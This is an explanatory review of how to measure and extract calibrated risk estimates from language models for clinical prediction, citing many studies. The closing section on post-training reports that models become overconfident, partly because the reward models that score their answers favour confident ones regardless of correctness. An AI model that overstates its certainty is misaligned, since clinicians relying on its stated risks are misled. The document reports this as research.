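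Adding bins can inflate ECE, because each bin then has fewer patients and its observed frequency varies more by chance. In a bin of n patients with a true risk of p, the observed frequency differs from p by about √(2p(1 − p) / (πn)) on average. ECE counts every difference as a positive error, so the differences do not cancel between bins. If a perfectly calibrated model's risks all lie close to 34% and its patients are sorted into ten bins of equal size, its ECE will average about 0.12 with 100 patients, 0.04 with 1,000 and 0.01 with 10,000. For the three groups in the sepsis cohort, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.05 even if the true risks were 10%, 50% and 90%, well below the measured 0.14.

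Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, studied this problem by simulation, where the true error is known. They found that the upward bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models, which is awkward for anyone trying to show that a model is well calibrated. The number of bins with the least bias grows with the sample. In one set of simulations, detecting a true error of 2% took more than 10,000 cases, and with fewer than 500 cases only errors above 10% could be detected reliably. (These figures are for a version of ECE that squares the gaps before averaging and then takes the square root.)

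They also compared bins of equal width, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, with bins that hold equal numbers of cases. The equal-count version, which some papers call adaptive calibration error, was consistently less biased. Most image classifiers' confidences cluster near 100%, so with equal-width bins, nearly all cases fall into the top bin and only a handful into the others. Bentegeac and colleagues collected confidence ratings that cluster in the same way, and they used the equal-count version.

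Equal-count bins can also arbitrarily separate patients who share the same stated risk. Splitting the sepsis cohort into four groups of 25 would create two groups in which every patient was given 10%, and ECE would depend on how the ten sepsis cases happened to be divided between them. For models that state a few round numbers, the simplest choice is one bin per number, provided that each bin has enough patients.

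There are better estimators for finely graded predictions. One subtracts an estimate of the chance error in each bin. Another, proposed by Roelofs and colleagues, increases the number of equal-count bins while the observed frequency keeps rising from one bin to the next. The choice of estimator can change which correction method is selected. When Roelofs and colleagues used each estimator to choose among three methods for ten image classifiers, ordinary ECE matched their best estimate of the right choice for three classifiers, and the new estimator matched it for seven. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, have since derived limits on the bias of both kinds of bins and used them to find the number of bins that minimises it.

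Small samples make some published comparisons of language models' calibration hard to interpret. Boie and colleagues tested six models on 100 questions in each of 20 specialties, computed the expected calibration error (ECE) for each specialty and averaged the results. The average ECE was 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.063 for GPT-5 and 0.127 for GPT-4o. With 100 questions per specialty, a perfectly calibrated model that was right 90% of the time would have an average ECE of about 0.02 if all its confidences fell in one bin, and about 0.05 if they were spread evenly over five. Chance could therefore account for much of the ECE of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and the difference between them is not meaningful. GPT-4o's ECE is too large for chance alone to explain.

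The same caution applies to GPT-5's good result on hospital events, where Turtel and colleagues found a gap of about four percentage points on 500 questions. If the questions are split into ten groups of 50, a perfectly calibrated model that ranked patients equally well would show roughly the same gap by chance. The result is compatible with excellent calibration, but 500 questions are too few to establish it.

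### The Brier score

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated risk p_i and the outcome y_i, which is 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 otherwise:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (p_i − y_i)².

In the sepsis cohort, a patient given a 10% probability of sepsis contributes a squared error of 0.9² = 0.81 if they have sepsis and 0.1² = 0.01 if they don't. The average over all 100 patients is 0.226.

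Squaring the difference has an important consequence. If a patient's true risk is q and the model states p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is lowest when p = q. Statisticians call a measure with this property proper: on average, no other set of predictions can beat the true probabilities. The mean absolute difference looks similar but is improper. For a patient with a true risk of 20%, stating 20% gives an expected absolute error of 0.32, and stating 0% gives 0.20, so a developer who minimised it would end up with a model that rounds risks to 0 or 100%.

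A measure is strictly proper if only the true probabilities achieve the best expected score. Van Calster and colleagues classify both the Brier score and expected calibration error (ECE) as strictly proper. This is hard to accept for ECE, because a model that gives everyone the overall event rate has a true calibration error of 0, the same as a model that gives the true probabilities.

The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, and a standard formula separates them. When all patients in a group have the same stated risk p_g,

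Brier = Σ (n_g/N)(p_g − ȳ_g)² − Σ (n_g/N)(ȳ_g − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ),

where ȳ is the overall event rate. The first term is the calibration error, with gaps squared. The second, called resolution, measures how far the groups' observed frequencies differ from the event rate, and it lowers the score. The third depends only on the event rate and is the score for giving everybody that rate. For the sepsis cohort the formula gives 0.026 − 0.024 + 0.224 = 0.226. The model gains slightly less from separating patients than it loses through miscalibration.

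The next table compares its predictions with two alternatives for the same patients. The last column is log loss, another proper score, explained below.

| Prediction | Average risk | ECE | AUROC | Brier | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 50% or 90%, as stated | 38% | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.226 | 0.677 |
| 34% for everybody | 34% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.224 | 0.641 |
| 20%, 40% or 60%, as observed | 34% | 0 | 0.68 | 0.200 | 0.587 |

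The model's Brier score is slightly worse than that of a constant prediction that ignores the patient's record. Replacing the model's three probabilities with the observed frequencies lowers the score to 0.200 and leaves the ranking unchanged. This is the lowest possible score for these three groups because the frequencies come from the same outcomes used to test them. A correction would do somewhat worse on new patients. ECE does not distinguish the second row from the third.

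A Brier score of 0.226 is therefore hard to interpret without the base-rate score of 0.224. The base-rate score varies widely between groups of patients. With the 90-day death rates that Zhan and colleagues found, it would be 0.061 in breast cancer and 0.199 in pancreatic cancer. A model with a Brier score of 0.10 would be worse than predicting the event rate for every patient in the first group, but very good in the second. The scaled Brier score adjusts for this. It is 1 minus the ratio of the model's score to the base-rate score, so 0 means no better than predicting the event rate and 1 means perfect. ADNEX scored 0.47 and the sepsis model scores −0.01.

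In the tests by Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-4o's stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.10, the best of the nine models. But GPT-4o answered 89% of the questions correctly, so a constant confidence of 89% would have scored about the same (0.89 × 0.11 = 0.098). Its low score came almost entirely from its high accuracy. Phi-3-Mini, the smallest model, was right 56.5% of the time, and its stated confidence scored 0.42, far worse than the 0.246 that a constant confidence of 56.5% would have scored.

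Scores from different papers may also be on different scales. For questions with several options, some researchers sum the squared errors over all the options, so scores range from 0 to 2. Mariya used this version, in which a uniform guess among four options scores 0.75. Before correction, both models in that study scored between 0.81 and 1.03 across both languages, which is worse than uniform guessing.

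### Log loss

Log loss, also called cross-entropy, replaces the squared difference with a logarithm:

Log loss = −(1/N) Σ [y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i)].

Log loss is strictly proper, like the Brier score, and developers commonly use it to train models. The two scores differ mainly in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. For a patient who has sepsis, a stated risk of 10% adds 0.81 to the Brier total and 2.3 to the log loss total. A stated risk of 1% adds 0.98 and 4.6. A stated risk of 0% adds 1 to the Brier total, the maximum for one patient, but makes the log loss infinite.

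This makes log loss useful where a confident mistake could be fatal. In the sepsis cohort, it also separates the model more clearly from a constant prediction of 34%. The difference is 6% of the constant's score, compared with less than 1% for the Brier score. However, a single answer can decide the result. Language models sometimes state 0% or 100%, and analysts then have to replace these with values such as 0.1% and 99.9%. A paper should report the replacement values because the size of the penalty depends on them.

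### Average risk, calibration intercept and slope

The simplest check compares the average stated risk with the event rate. In the sepsis cohort, these are 38% and 34%. Clinical papers often give the ratio of observed to expected events, here 34/38 = 0.89, where a value below 1 means the model overestimates risk. ADNEX had a ratio of 1.23, so 23% more tumours were malignant than it predicted. The gap in the sepsis cohort is only four points because errors in opposite directions partly cancel, as in the earlier cohort.

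The calibration intercept and slope give more information about the pattern of errors. Both use log odds, L = log(p / (1 − p)), which are 0 at a risk of 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%. The analyst fits two logistic regressions to the outcomes:

log odds of the outcome = a + L, which gives the calibration intercept a;

log odds of the outcome = c + bL, which gives the calibration slope b.

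A well-calibrated model has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. The intercept is negative when predicted risks are too high on average and positive when they are too low. The slope is below 1 when predicted risks are too extreme and above 1 when they are too close to the average.

For the sepsis cohort, the intercept is −0.30, so multiplying the stated odds by about 0.74 would make the average stated risk match the observed rate. The slope of 0.41 is the more serious problem. In the second regression, c is −0.46, so a patient with a stated risk of 90% has fitted log odds of −0.46 + 0.41 × 2.2, or about 0.44. That corresponds to a risk of 61%, close to the observed 60%.

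The intercept and slope measure different faults, which call for different remedies. ADNEX had an intercept of 0.81 and a slope of 0.93, so its predicted risks were too low but had about the right spread. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) describe a model for coronary artery disease that had both faults when tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, with an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63. A slope below 1 is typical of a model that has learned chance patterns in its training data.

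The same paper warns that an intercept near 0 and a slope near 1 do not guarantee good calibration, because the second regression fits a straight line and the true relationship may be curved. A model's probabilities could be too high in the middle of the range and too low at both ends, and the line would average out these errors. Calculating the intercept and slope also requires finite log odds, so answers of 0% and 100% cause the same difficulty as in log loss.

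A model whose calibration curve lies on the diagonal can still misestimate risk within groups of patients, as the constant prediction of 34% does. Van Calster and colleagues call risks strongly calibrated if they are correct for every combination of patient characteristics, which they consider unattainable in practice. A hospital can still draw separate calibration curves for a few important groups, as Van Calster and colleagues do in the 2024 guidance for women before and after menopause.

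### How many patients a calibration curve needs

*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) shows how unreliable a small calibration study can be. It simulated 100 studies of a model that predicts whether patients in hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate, and assumed that the model's stated risks were exactly right. Each study had 100 patients, about 43 of whom deteriorated. With enough patients, every calibration curve would have followed the diagonal, where the observed frequency equals the stated risk. With only 100, the curves ranged from about 0% to 30% at stated risks below 5%, and from about 60% to 100% at a stated risk of 90%. A hospital that ran only one such study could have wrongly concluded that the model was unsafe.

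As a common rule of thumb, estimating the AUROC and calibration slope requires at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it, and a calibration curve requires at least 200 of each. The sepsis cohort has only 34 events, too few for either. At its event rate of 34%, reaching 200 events would require about 590 patients. Death within 90 days in breast cancer has an event rate of 6.5%, so reaching 200 events would require about 3,100.

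In simulations reported in *External validation of clinical prediction models* (Snell, Archer and colleagues, 2021), precise estimates of calibration often required more than 200 events and 200 non-events. The number needed also depends on how widely the model's stated risks vary, so Riley and colleagues recommend calculating the sample size for each study from the expected event rate, the expected AUROC and the distribution of stated risks.

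*Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models* reports that the covid-19 model needed 347 patients to estimate the AUROC, 423 for the ratio of observed to expected events, and 949, including 408 events, for the calibration slope. The target for the slope was a 95% interval no more than 0.3 wide, so an estimate of 1 would still leave values from 0.85 to 1.15 plausible. A study large enough to show that a model ranks patients well can therefore be much too small to check whether its predicted risks are accurate.

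### What language model papers report and what clinical statisticians recommend

Papers on language models tend to report accuracy and ECE. Boie and colleagues chose ECE as their primary measure because it gives the average mismatch between confidence and correctness as a single number. It also suits their design, since testing six models across 20 specialties produces 120 results, too many to compare easily as diagrams. Some studies, including those by Mariya and by Bentegeac and colleagues, also report the AUROC and Brier score. All three studies used exam questions and measured confidence in answers, not the probability of outcomes.

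Guidance from the clinical statisticians Van Calster and colleagues, first released as a preprint, reviews 32 measures and recommends four items: the AUROC, a calibration plot, a plot of the stated risks for patients with and without the outcome, and a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, which weighs correct decisions against unnecessary treatment. The published version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), keeps the same four and lists no single-number summary of calibration as essential. The preprint's objection to ECE is that it hides the nature and direction of the errors and depends on how the predictions are grouped. The preprint describes the Brier score and log loss as sound, and convenient for comparing models on the same data, but favours assessing discrimination and calibration separately.

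They advise against using accuracy at all, because it can favor a model with worse probabilities. After they corrected ADNEX's risks for the 894 women, its ECE improved from 0.091 to 0.017 and its Brier score from 0.133 to 0.118, but its accuracy at the 10% threshold for advanced surgery fell from 79% to 69%. The corrected model classified more women as high risk, so it missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms. Accuracy counts the two errors equally, whereas a 10% threshold implies that missing a cancer is nine times as harmful as an unnecessary operation.

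Clinical researchers disagree about whether studies must report the calibration slope and intercept. *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models*, a review of models for infections in dialysis patients, calls them "minimally necessary", partly because another hospital needs them to correct a model. Van Calster and colleagues consider them optional if there is a calibration plot. In practice, none of the studies in the dialysis review reported them, and *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in heart surgery, notes that machine-learning studies in medicine omit calibration more often than any other measure.

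The clinical statisticians have the better case when the goal is to estimate patients' risks, because a doctor needs to know whether a stated 10% is too high or too low, and ECE does not show this. ECE is mainly useful for ranking many models on the same set of thousands of questions, where the noise is small and no treatment decision depends on a threshold.

### A minimum set to report

A study that tests a language model's risk estimates should report at least the following, with confidence intervals for the calibration measures and the AUROC:

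- **The data:** the number of patients and events, how the researchers determined the outcome, and whether the model's number is an outcome probability or its confidence in an answer. The exact prompt and the number of runs averaged belong here too, since both can change the estimate.
- **A reliability diagram**, with the distribution of stated risks for patients with and without the outcome.
- **The average stated risk beside the event rate, and the calibration intercept and slope.** These take one line, and another hospital can use them to correct the model.
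- **The AUROC**, as the measure of discrimination.
- **The Brier score beside the base-rate score for the same patients.** Log loss is a good addition if the paper explains how it handled answers of 0% and 100%.
- **ECE, if the authors want to compare with other papers**, together with the number and type of bins and the value that a perfectly calibrated model would show with the same number of patients.

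If the authors propose a threshold for treatment, they should add net benefit at that threshold.

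## Getting a probability from a single model

Measuring calibration requires a probability for each patient, but a language model produces text. Researchers get a probability from the model in six main ways, which differ in what access to the model they require and how many times it has to run.

| Method | What the tester does | Access needed | Runs per patient | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
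| Token probability | Reads the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token | Token probabilities | 1 | Goes to almost 0 or 1 once the model has reasoned in text |
| Whole-answer likelihood | Multiplies the probabilities of all tokens in an answer | Token probabilities | 1 per answer | Depends on length and wording |
| Verbalised confidence | Asks for a number | Text only | 1 or 2 | Clusters on a few round numbers |
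| Self-consistency | Repeats the question and counts the answers | Text only | 10 to 20 | Measures how often the model says "yes", which may not be the risk |
| Semantic entropy | Repeats the question and groups the answers by meaning | Text, plus a model that does the grouping | 10 or more, plus comparisons | Depends on the grouping |
| Classifier on internal representations | Trains a small model on the language model's internal numbers | Model weights and labelled patients | 1, after training | Needs retraining when the language model changes |

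### The probability of "Yes" against "No"

The tester ends the prompt with a question that has a one-token answer, such as "Does the patient have sepsis?", and reads the probabilities of the possible next tokens. Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.12, "No" has 0.68, and all other tokens together have 0.20. Dividing the probability of "Yes" by the total for the two answers gives 0.12 / 0.80, or 15%. This takes one run of the model and no random sampling.

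Gu, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Medical Predictions of Large Language Models*, compared token probabilities with stated ones in six open models. They used four sets of exam questions and one set of questions about patients' social circumstances, all reduced to two options. Token probabilities had the higher AUROC in all but one test. The stated probabilities were usually multiples of ten per cent, which creates many ties. Sometimes a model gave its chosen answer a probability below 50%. But both kinds of probability were mostly near 0 or 1, even when the answer was wrong.

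Token probabilities are also easier to train. *TRIAGE* (2026), which predicts patients' outcomes from irregular hospital measurements, points out that fine-tuning on known outcomes directly minimises the log loss of the answer token. A stated probability has no correct value to train on, because nobody knows a patient's true risk. Training the model to state the outcome as a probability would make it write only 0% or 100%.

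The same token probability can mean different things in different models. *TCMQA* (2026), a test on traditional Chinese medicine, measured the gap in probability between open models' answers and the alternatives, on a logarithmic scale. Accuracy rose with this margin in every model family, but Qwen2.5's margins ran up to 20 while Qwen3.5's covered a much narrower range. A hospital that switched models would therefore need a new cut-off for trusting an answer.

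Lack of access to token probabilities is a serious limitation. Gu and colleagues noted in 2024 that the interfaces for Claude and Gemini did not return them, and Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave both models out of their study for the same reason.

A deeper problem arises when the model reasons in text before it answers. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) sampled many reasoned answers to each question and found that the probability of the final decision token was almost always extremely close to 1, whether the decision was right or wrong. By then the text already contains the conclusion, and the last token only repeats it. If r stands for one chain of reasoning, the model's overall probability of "yes" is

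P(yes) = Σ P(r) × P(yes | r),

summed over all the chains it might write. The final token gives P(yes | r) for one chain only. Estimating the sum requires several chains, which removes the method's advantage in cost.

### The likelihood of a whole answer

When an answer is longer than one token, its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the text before it. A tester can score two complete sentences this way, such as "The patient will survive" and "The patient will die in hospital", and divide each score by the sum of both so that the results add up to one.

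Multiplying token probabilities gives long answers lower likelihoods simply because they are long. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a three-token answer has a likelihood of 0.73 and a ten-token answer 0.35. The usual correction is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, p^(1/T) for an answer with likelihood p and T tokens, which is 0.9 for both. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) computes this mean both over the entire response and over only the tokens of the final answer.

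Even after normalising for length, the probability of a response depends on its wording. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are the same diagnosis, but the model splits its probability between them, so each phrase can have a low probability even when the diagnosis has a high one. Bentegeac and colleagues also tested perplexity, a measure based on the likelihood of the whole response. For Llama 3.1-70B, perplexity separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.84 for the probability of the answer letter alone. Their prompt required a fixed sentence around the letter, so most tokens in the response carried no information about the medical question.

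### Asking the model for a number

Verbalised confidence needs only a text interface. The tester can ask about the outcome directly ("How likely is it that the patient has sepsis?") or ask the model to rate an answer it has given. Boie and colleagues first got the model's answer, then sent the question and answer back to it and asked for a score from 0 to 100.

A model can also state a probability for every option. Dani, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives*, asked eight older models how likely it was that a patient's seizures began in each of seven brain regions. This shows a clinician the alternatives as well as the most likely one, but it depends on output that the software can read. If a model returned no usable number for a region, the software recorded 0%, so a formatting error looked the same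 as ruling the region out.

Bentegeac and colleagues found that the probabilities models state tend to cluster at a few round values. Asking a model for several guesses, each with a probability, reduces the calibration error, according to earlier research summarised in *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026). *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that even in models trained with rewards for accurate confidence, stated values still clustered heavily at a few high numbers unless an extra round of fine-tuning came before that training.

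The probability a model states can differ from its token probabilities. *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (2024) gave models problems about coins and dice. The models usually picked the most likely outcome in multiple-choice questions, but when they continued an equivalent text, their token probabilities often favoured an unlikely outcome. Validating a model's stated probabilities therefore does not validate its token probabilities, or vice versa.

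### Repeating the question and counting the answers

Self-consistency means asking a model the same question several times and using the share of responses that give an answer as that answer's probability. If a model answers "yes" eight out of ten times when asked whether a patient will need dialysis, the estimate is 0.8, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10), or about 0.13. The 95% Wilson interval for the model's long-run rate of "yes" runs from about 49% to 94%.

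The standard error formula fails when all the answers agree, because it gives zero. If the model outputs "yes" at a rate r, the chance of ten "no" answers in a row is (1 − r)¹⁰, which stays above 5% until r reaches about 26%. Ten "no" answers out of ten are therefore compatible with a "yes" rate of up to about 26%. With a hundred out of a hundred, the limit falls to about 3%.

More runs give a better estimate of how often the model answers "yes", but that rate need not equal the patient's risk. If patients have a 10% risk of dying in hospital, a model that estimates this risk exactly can still answer "no" in every run, because "no" is the better answer for each patient. Self-consistency then gives a risk of 0% for these patients, 0% for patients at 40% risk, and 100% for patients at 60% risk. It recovers the true risk only if the model answers "yes" at a rate equal to the risk, such as one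 run in ten for a 10% risk, and the question contains no instruction to do that. Ten identical answers also overstate confidence in the answer, which should be 90% rather than 100% for patients at 10% risk.

It is better to ask the model for the risk as a number in each run and average the numbers, as Kobayashi and colleagues did. Recent models' estimates may vary little between runs. *A Multidisciplinary Team–Based Large Language Model Framework for Predicting Postoperative Neurological Complications* (2026) repeated GPT-5's risk estimates for surgical patients and found an average within-patient standard deviation of only 1.5 to 2.3 percentage points.

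Repetition also takes time. In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 took an average of 71 seconds for one answer and 29 minutes for twenty, using about 128,000 tokens per case. Running the calls in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the number of tokens. The study's results stabilised after about ten runs.

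### Grouping free-text answers by meaning

Counting matching answers works when the answers are "yes" and "no", but free-text diagnoses rarely match word for word. Semantic entropy is computed by sampling several answers, grouping those that mean the same thing and taking the entropy over the groups. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other.

Suppose ten runs give "heart attack" four times, "myocardial infarction" four times and "pulmonary embolism" twice. Counting these as three different answers gives an entropy of 1.52 bits. The first two mean the same thing, so grouping the answers by meaning gives an eight-to-two split and an entropy of 0.72 bits. The lower figure better describes the model's uncertainty, because about half of the higher figure comes from differences in wording.

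Entropy is not a probability, so a clinician cannot read 0.72 bits as a risk, but the share of answers in the largest group, here 80%, can serve as a confidence in that diagnosis. This share has the same weakness as self-consistency, because it measures how often the model gives an answer rather than how often that answer is correct. Grouping the answers can also introduce errors. "Bacterial pneumonia" implies "pneumonia" but not the reverse, so a rule that requires implication in both directions puts them in different groups. Whether they should be separated depends on whether the treatment differs.

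In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues applied the approach to false statements by language models. Bentegeac and colleagues considered it too expensive for clinical use at present, but this objection is weaker if the approach is used for a few difficult cases a day rather than for every patient on a ward.

### Training a classifier on the model's internal numbers

Before a language model computes its token probabilities, it represents the input as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state or embedding. A tester can ignore the model's text and train a small classifier on these numbers, using patients whose outcomes are known. The simplest classifier estimates the risk as 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))), where h is the hidden state and training sets the weights w and the constant b.

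*RePrompT* (2026), a system for predicting outcomes from a patient's successive hospital visits, adds a layer of this kind because the model would otherwise generate a probability the way it generates any other text. The classifier is trained on real outcomes to predict the patient's risk rather than the most plausible next word.

This approach requires labelled patients and access to the model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not release for their leading models. A hospital with enough labelled patients can also train a conventional model on the original measurements, so the language model is worth the extra effort only if it improves on that. *ClinicRealm* (2026) found that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1-Think, asked for predictions without any training on the task, generally did worse than conventional models trained on the full dataset. The language models compared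 much more favourably when there were only a handful of training patients.

### Three methods on the same 660 patients

Gao and colleagues compared token probabilities, verbalised confidence and a classifier on internal representations, using the records of 660 hospital patients and three diagnoses that doctors had confirmed by reviewing the charts. The language models were Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama3-70B-chat. As a benchmark, they trained gradient-boosted trees, a standard method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, on the original measurements. The classifier also used gradient-boosted trees, but its inputs were the language models' internal representations, which had 4,096 numbers per patient for Mistral and 8,192 for Llama3. They trained on four-fifths of the patients and tested on the rest, rotating until every patient had been in a test group.

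The benchmark ranked patients best for all three diagnoses. The classifier that used internal representations came closest, and nearly matched the benchmark for sepsis. Token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.499 and verbalised confidence 0.509, about the same as guessing.

The calibration errors are harder to interpret. The table gives each method's expected calibration error (ECE) for prompts that left out the patient's sex, race and ethnicity.

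| Method | Sepsis (event rate 43%) | Arrhythmia (16%) | Heart failure (11%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees on original measurements | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Mistral, token probability | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Mistral, verbalised confidence | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Mistral, classifier | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Llama3, token probability | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Llama3, verbalised confidence | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
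| Llama3, classifier | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

For sepsis, token probabilities had a lower ECE than every other method, including the trained trees. They were still useless, because the models gave every patient a risk of about one-third (0.323 to 0.337) regardless of the record. That is fairly close to the event rate for sepsis but far from the rates for arrhythmia and heart failure, so the calibration error is larger for those two conditions.

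Llama3's verbalised confidence had an ECE of 0.77 for heart failure, which only 11% of patients had. For the ECE to be that large, the average stated risk must have been at least 66%, and it was probably nearer 88%. When the researchers added the patient's sex to the prompt, the ECE fell to 0.01. The extra word probably shifted the stated risks from one range the model often uses to another that happened to be near the event rate, since it could not have taught the model anything about heart failure.

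Gao and colleagues conclude that language models cannot provide reliable probabilities for these diagnoses. The evidence supports this for the two models and prompts they tested. Their template described every patient as "getting worse", which may have raised the stated risks.

Newer models can rank patients far better. Matsumoto, Ishihara and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal GPT-5 for Predicting Poor Functional Outcomes After Intracerebral Hemorrhage*, gave GPT-5 the admission data and brain scans of 175 patients with bleeding in the brain and asked it for the probability of death or lasting disability at discharge. Its AUROC was 0.85, the same as a conventional model trained on 352 earlier patients at the same hospital. Five repeated runs agreed almost perfectly, with an intraclass correlation of 0.95 (1 is complete agreement).

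GPT-5's probabilities were nevertheless poor. Its scaled Brier score was −0.17, so predicting the event rate of 79% for every patient would have done better, though the confidence interval (−0.58 to 0.10) doesn't rule out a small advantage for GPT-5. The trained model scored 0.23, and the older GPT-4.1 scored 0.13. GPT-5 underestimated the risk whereas Llama3 overestimated it, so a clinician couldn't correct the stated risks of both models with a single rule such as "subtract ten points".

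### Why studies of answer confidence disagree

Most medical comparisons of these methods test whether an answer is correct, and they do not agree on which method is best.

Bentegeac and colleagues found that, on US medical licensing questions, token probabilities were clearly better than stated confidence at separating right from wrong answers in all nine models. The AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.87 for token probabilities and from about 0.5 to 0.7 for stated confidence. Llama 3.1-70B was right 96% of the time when it gave its chosen letter a probability above 99%, and 59% of the time when the probability was lower. A cut-off that high is a sign of overconfidence. Token probabilities also worked less well outside English, with an AUROC of 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini on questions from mainland China.

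The ranking of methods reverses for free-text answers. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, chose self-consistency because it had beaten token probabilities and stated confidence in earlier medical tests. In those tests, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3 answered open-ended questions about diagnosis and treatment, fifteen times each. Agreement between answers distinguished correct from incorrect ones with an AUROC of up to 0.79, while the AUROC for token probabilities was often below 0.7.

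The format of the answer largely explains the difference. A single letter gives the whole decision in a multiple-choice question, whereas a free-text answer requires averaging over many tokens, most of which concern phrasing. The models in the open-ended tests had also reasoned before answering. The method of measuring agreement between answers mattered too. Similarity scores between embeddings gave the best discrimination but were badly calibrated because they clustered between 0.8 and 1.0. Having GPT-4 count matching answers gave slightly worse discrimination but better calibration.

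Self-consistency can also overstate confidence, because a model can repeat the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two DeepSeek models remained overconfident by this measure on 100 questions designed to trigger a familiar but wrong response.

The 2026 studies of self-reported confidence seem to conflict even though they tested some of the same models. Boie and colleagues used exam questions, and Han and colleagues used 94 ultrasound cases from a Korean teaching website.

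| Model | Exam accuracy | Exam ECE | Ultrasound accuracy | Ultrasound ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 0.06 | 67% | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89% | 0.06 | 49% | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 0.13 | 44% | 0.47 |

The ultrasound figures are for the first of twenty answers. Accuracy fell by 24 to 42 percentage points between the two tests, but stated confidence did not fall nearly enough to match. Much of the good calibration on exams therefore comes from the questions being easy, because a model that habitually gives 90% as its confidence is well calibrated wherever it is right 90% of the time. Chance affects an ECE based on 94 cases, but not enough to produce 0.34 or 0.47.

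The same effect may explain part of the variation between specialties in Boie and colleagues' results. The average ECE was 0.041 for dermatology questions, where accuracy was highest, and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where it was lowest. They suggest that dermatology may be better represented in the training data, but they did not control for question difficulty.

Han and colleagues also compared stated confidence with self-consistency (the share of runs that agreed), and the better method depended on the model. For Gemini 3 Pro, the first stated confidence was barely better than chance (AUROC 0.53), while self-consistency was good (0.79). For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first stated confidence did slightly better than self-consistency (0.71 against 0.67), but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance.

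Their preferred score multiplies the share of runs that chose a particular answer by the average confidence stated in those runs. If 12 of 20 runs choose an answer with an average confidence of 80%, the score is 0.6 × 80%, or 48%. This score had the highest AUROC in three of the four models, reaching 0.83 for Gemini 3 Pro, and the lowest ECE in three.

Part of the improvement in ECE arises because multiplying two numbers below 1 always gives a smaller one. This reduces overconfidence, but it makes a calibrated model underconfident. For example, a model that gives the same answer in 90% of runs, states 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time gets a combined score of 81%, which is too low. Han and colleagues also devised the score on the same cases they used to test it, and they call for validation on other data.

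### What post-training does to calibration

After a model learns to predict text, developers post-train it to follow instructions and give good answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) summarises research that found token probabilities to be generally well calibrated before post-training and significantly less well calibrated afterwards. One cause is that the models used to score answers during post-training often give confident answers higher scores, whether or not they are correct.

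Rewarding correct answers also pushes probabilities to the extremes, even if the scoring is flawless. Suppose 10% of patients with a certain record die, and a model says "yes" with probability π. If training rewards each correct answer with one point, the expected reward is

0.1π + 0.9(1 − π) = 0.9 − 0.8π,

which is highest at π = 0. The best strategy is always to say "no". Predicting text works differently because it minimises log loss, and the expected log loss for the same patients is lowest at π = 0.1. Training for accuracy therefore tends to produce exactly the model for which self-consistency and token probabilities report a risk of zero.

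Experiments support this. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tested reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which rewards a model when a program confirms its answer. The models were already poorly calibrated, with an ECE above 0.3 on mathematics, and during training their confidence rose and their overconfidence got worse. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed the open Tülu 3 models through successive stages of post-training and found that confident errors reached 2.79% of cases, nearly ten times the base model's rate.

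Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, has mixed effects on calibration. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that it can damage calibration considerably. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* found that it produced much better calibrated but less accurate models than reinforcement learning did. The findings probably differ because of the training data. General instructions teach a style of answering that may not match how often answers are right on a later test, whereas examples with decision labels train the same probability that the tester will use.

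Post-training also changes which method works best. Research from 2023, cited in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities in instruction-tuned models. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* cites a 2025 finding that stated confidence was usually worse than token probabilities in models trained by reinforcement learning. How methods rank on one generation of models is therefore weak evidence of how they will rank on the next.

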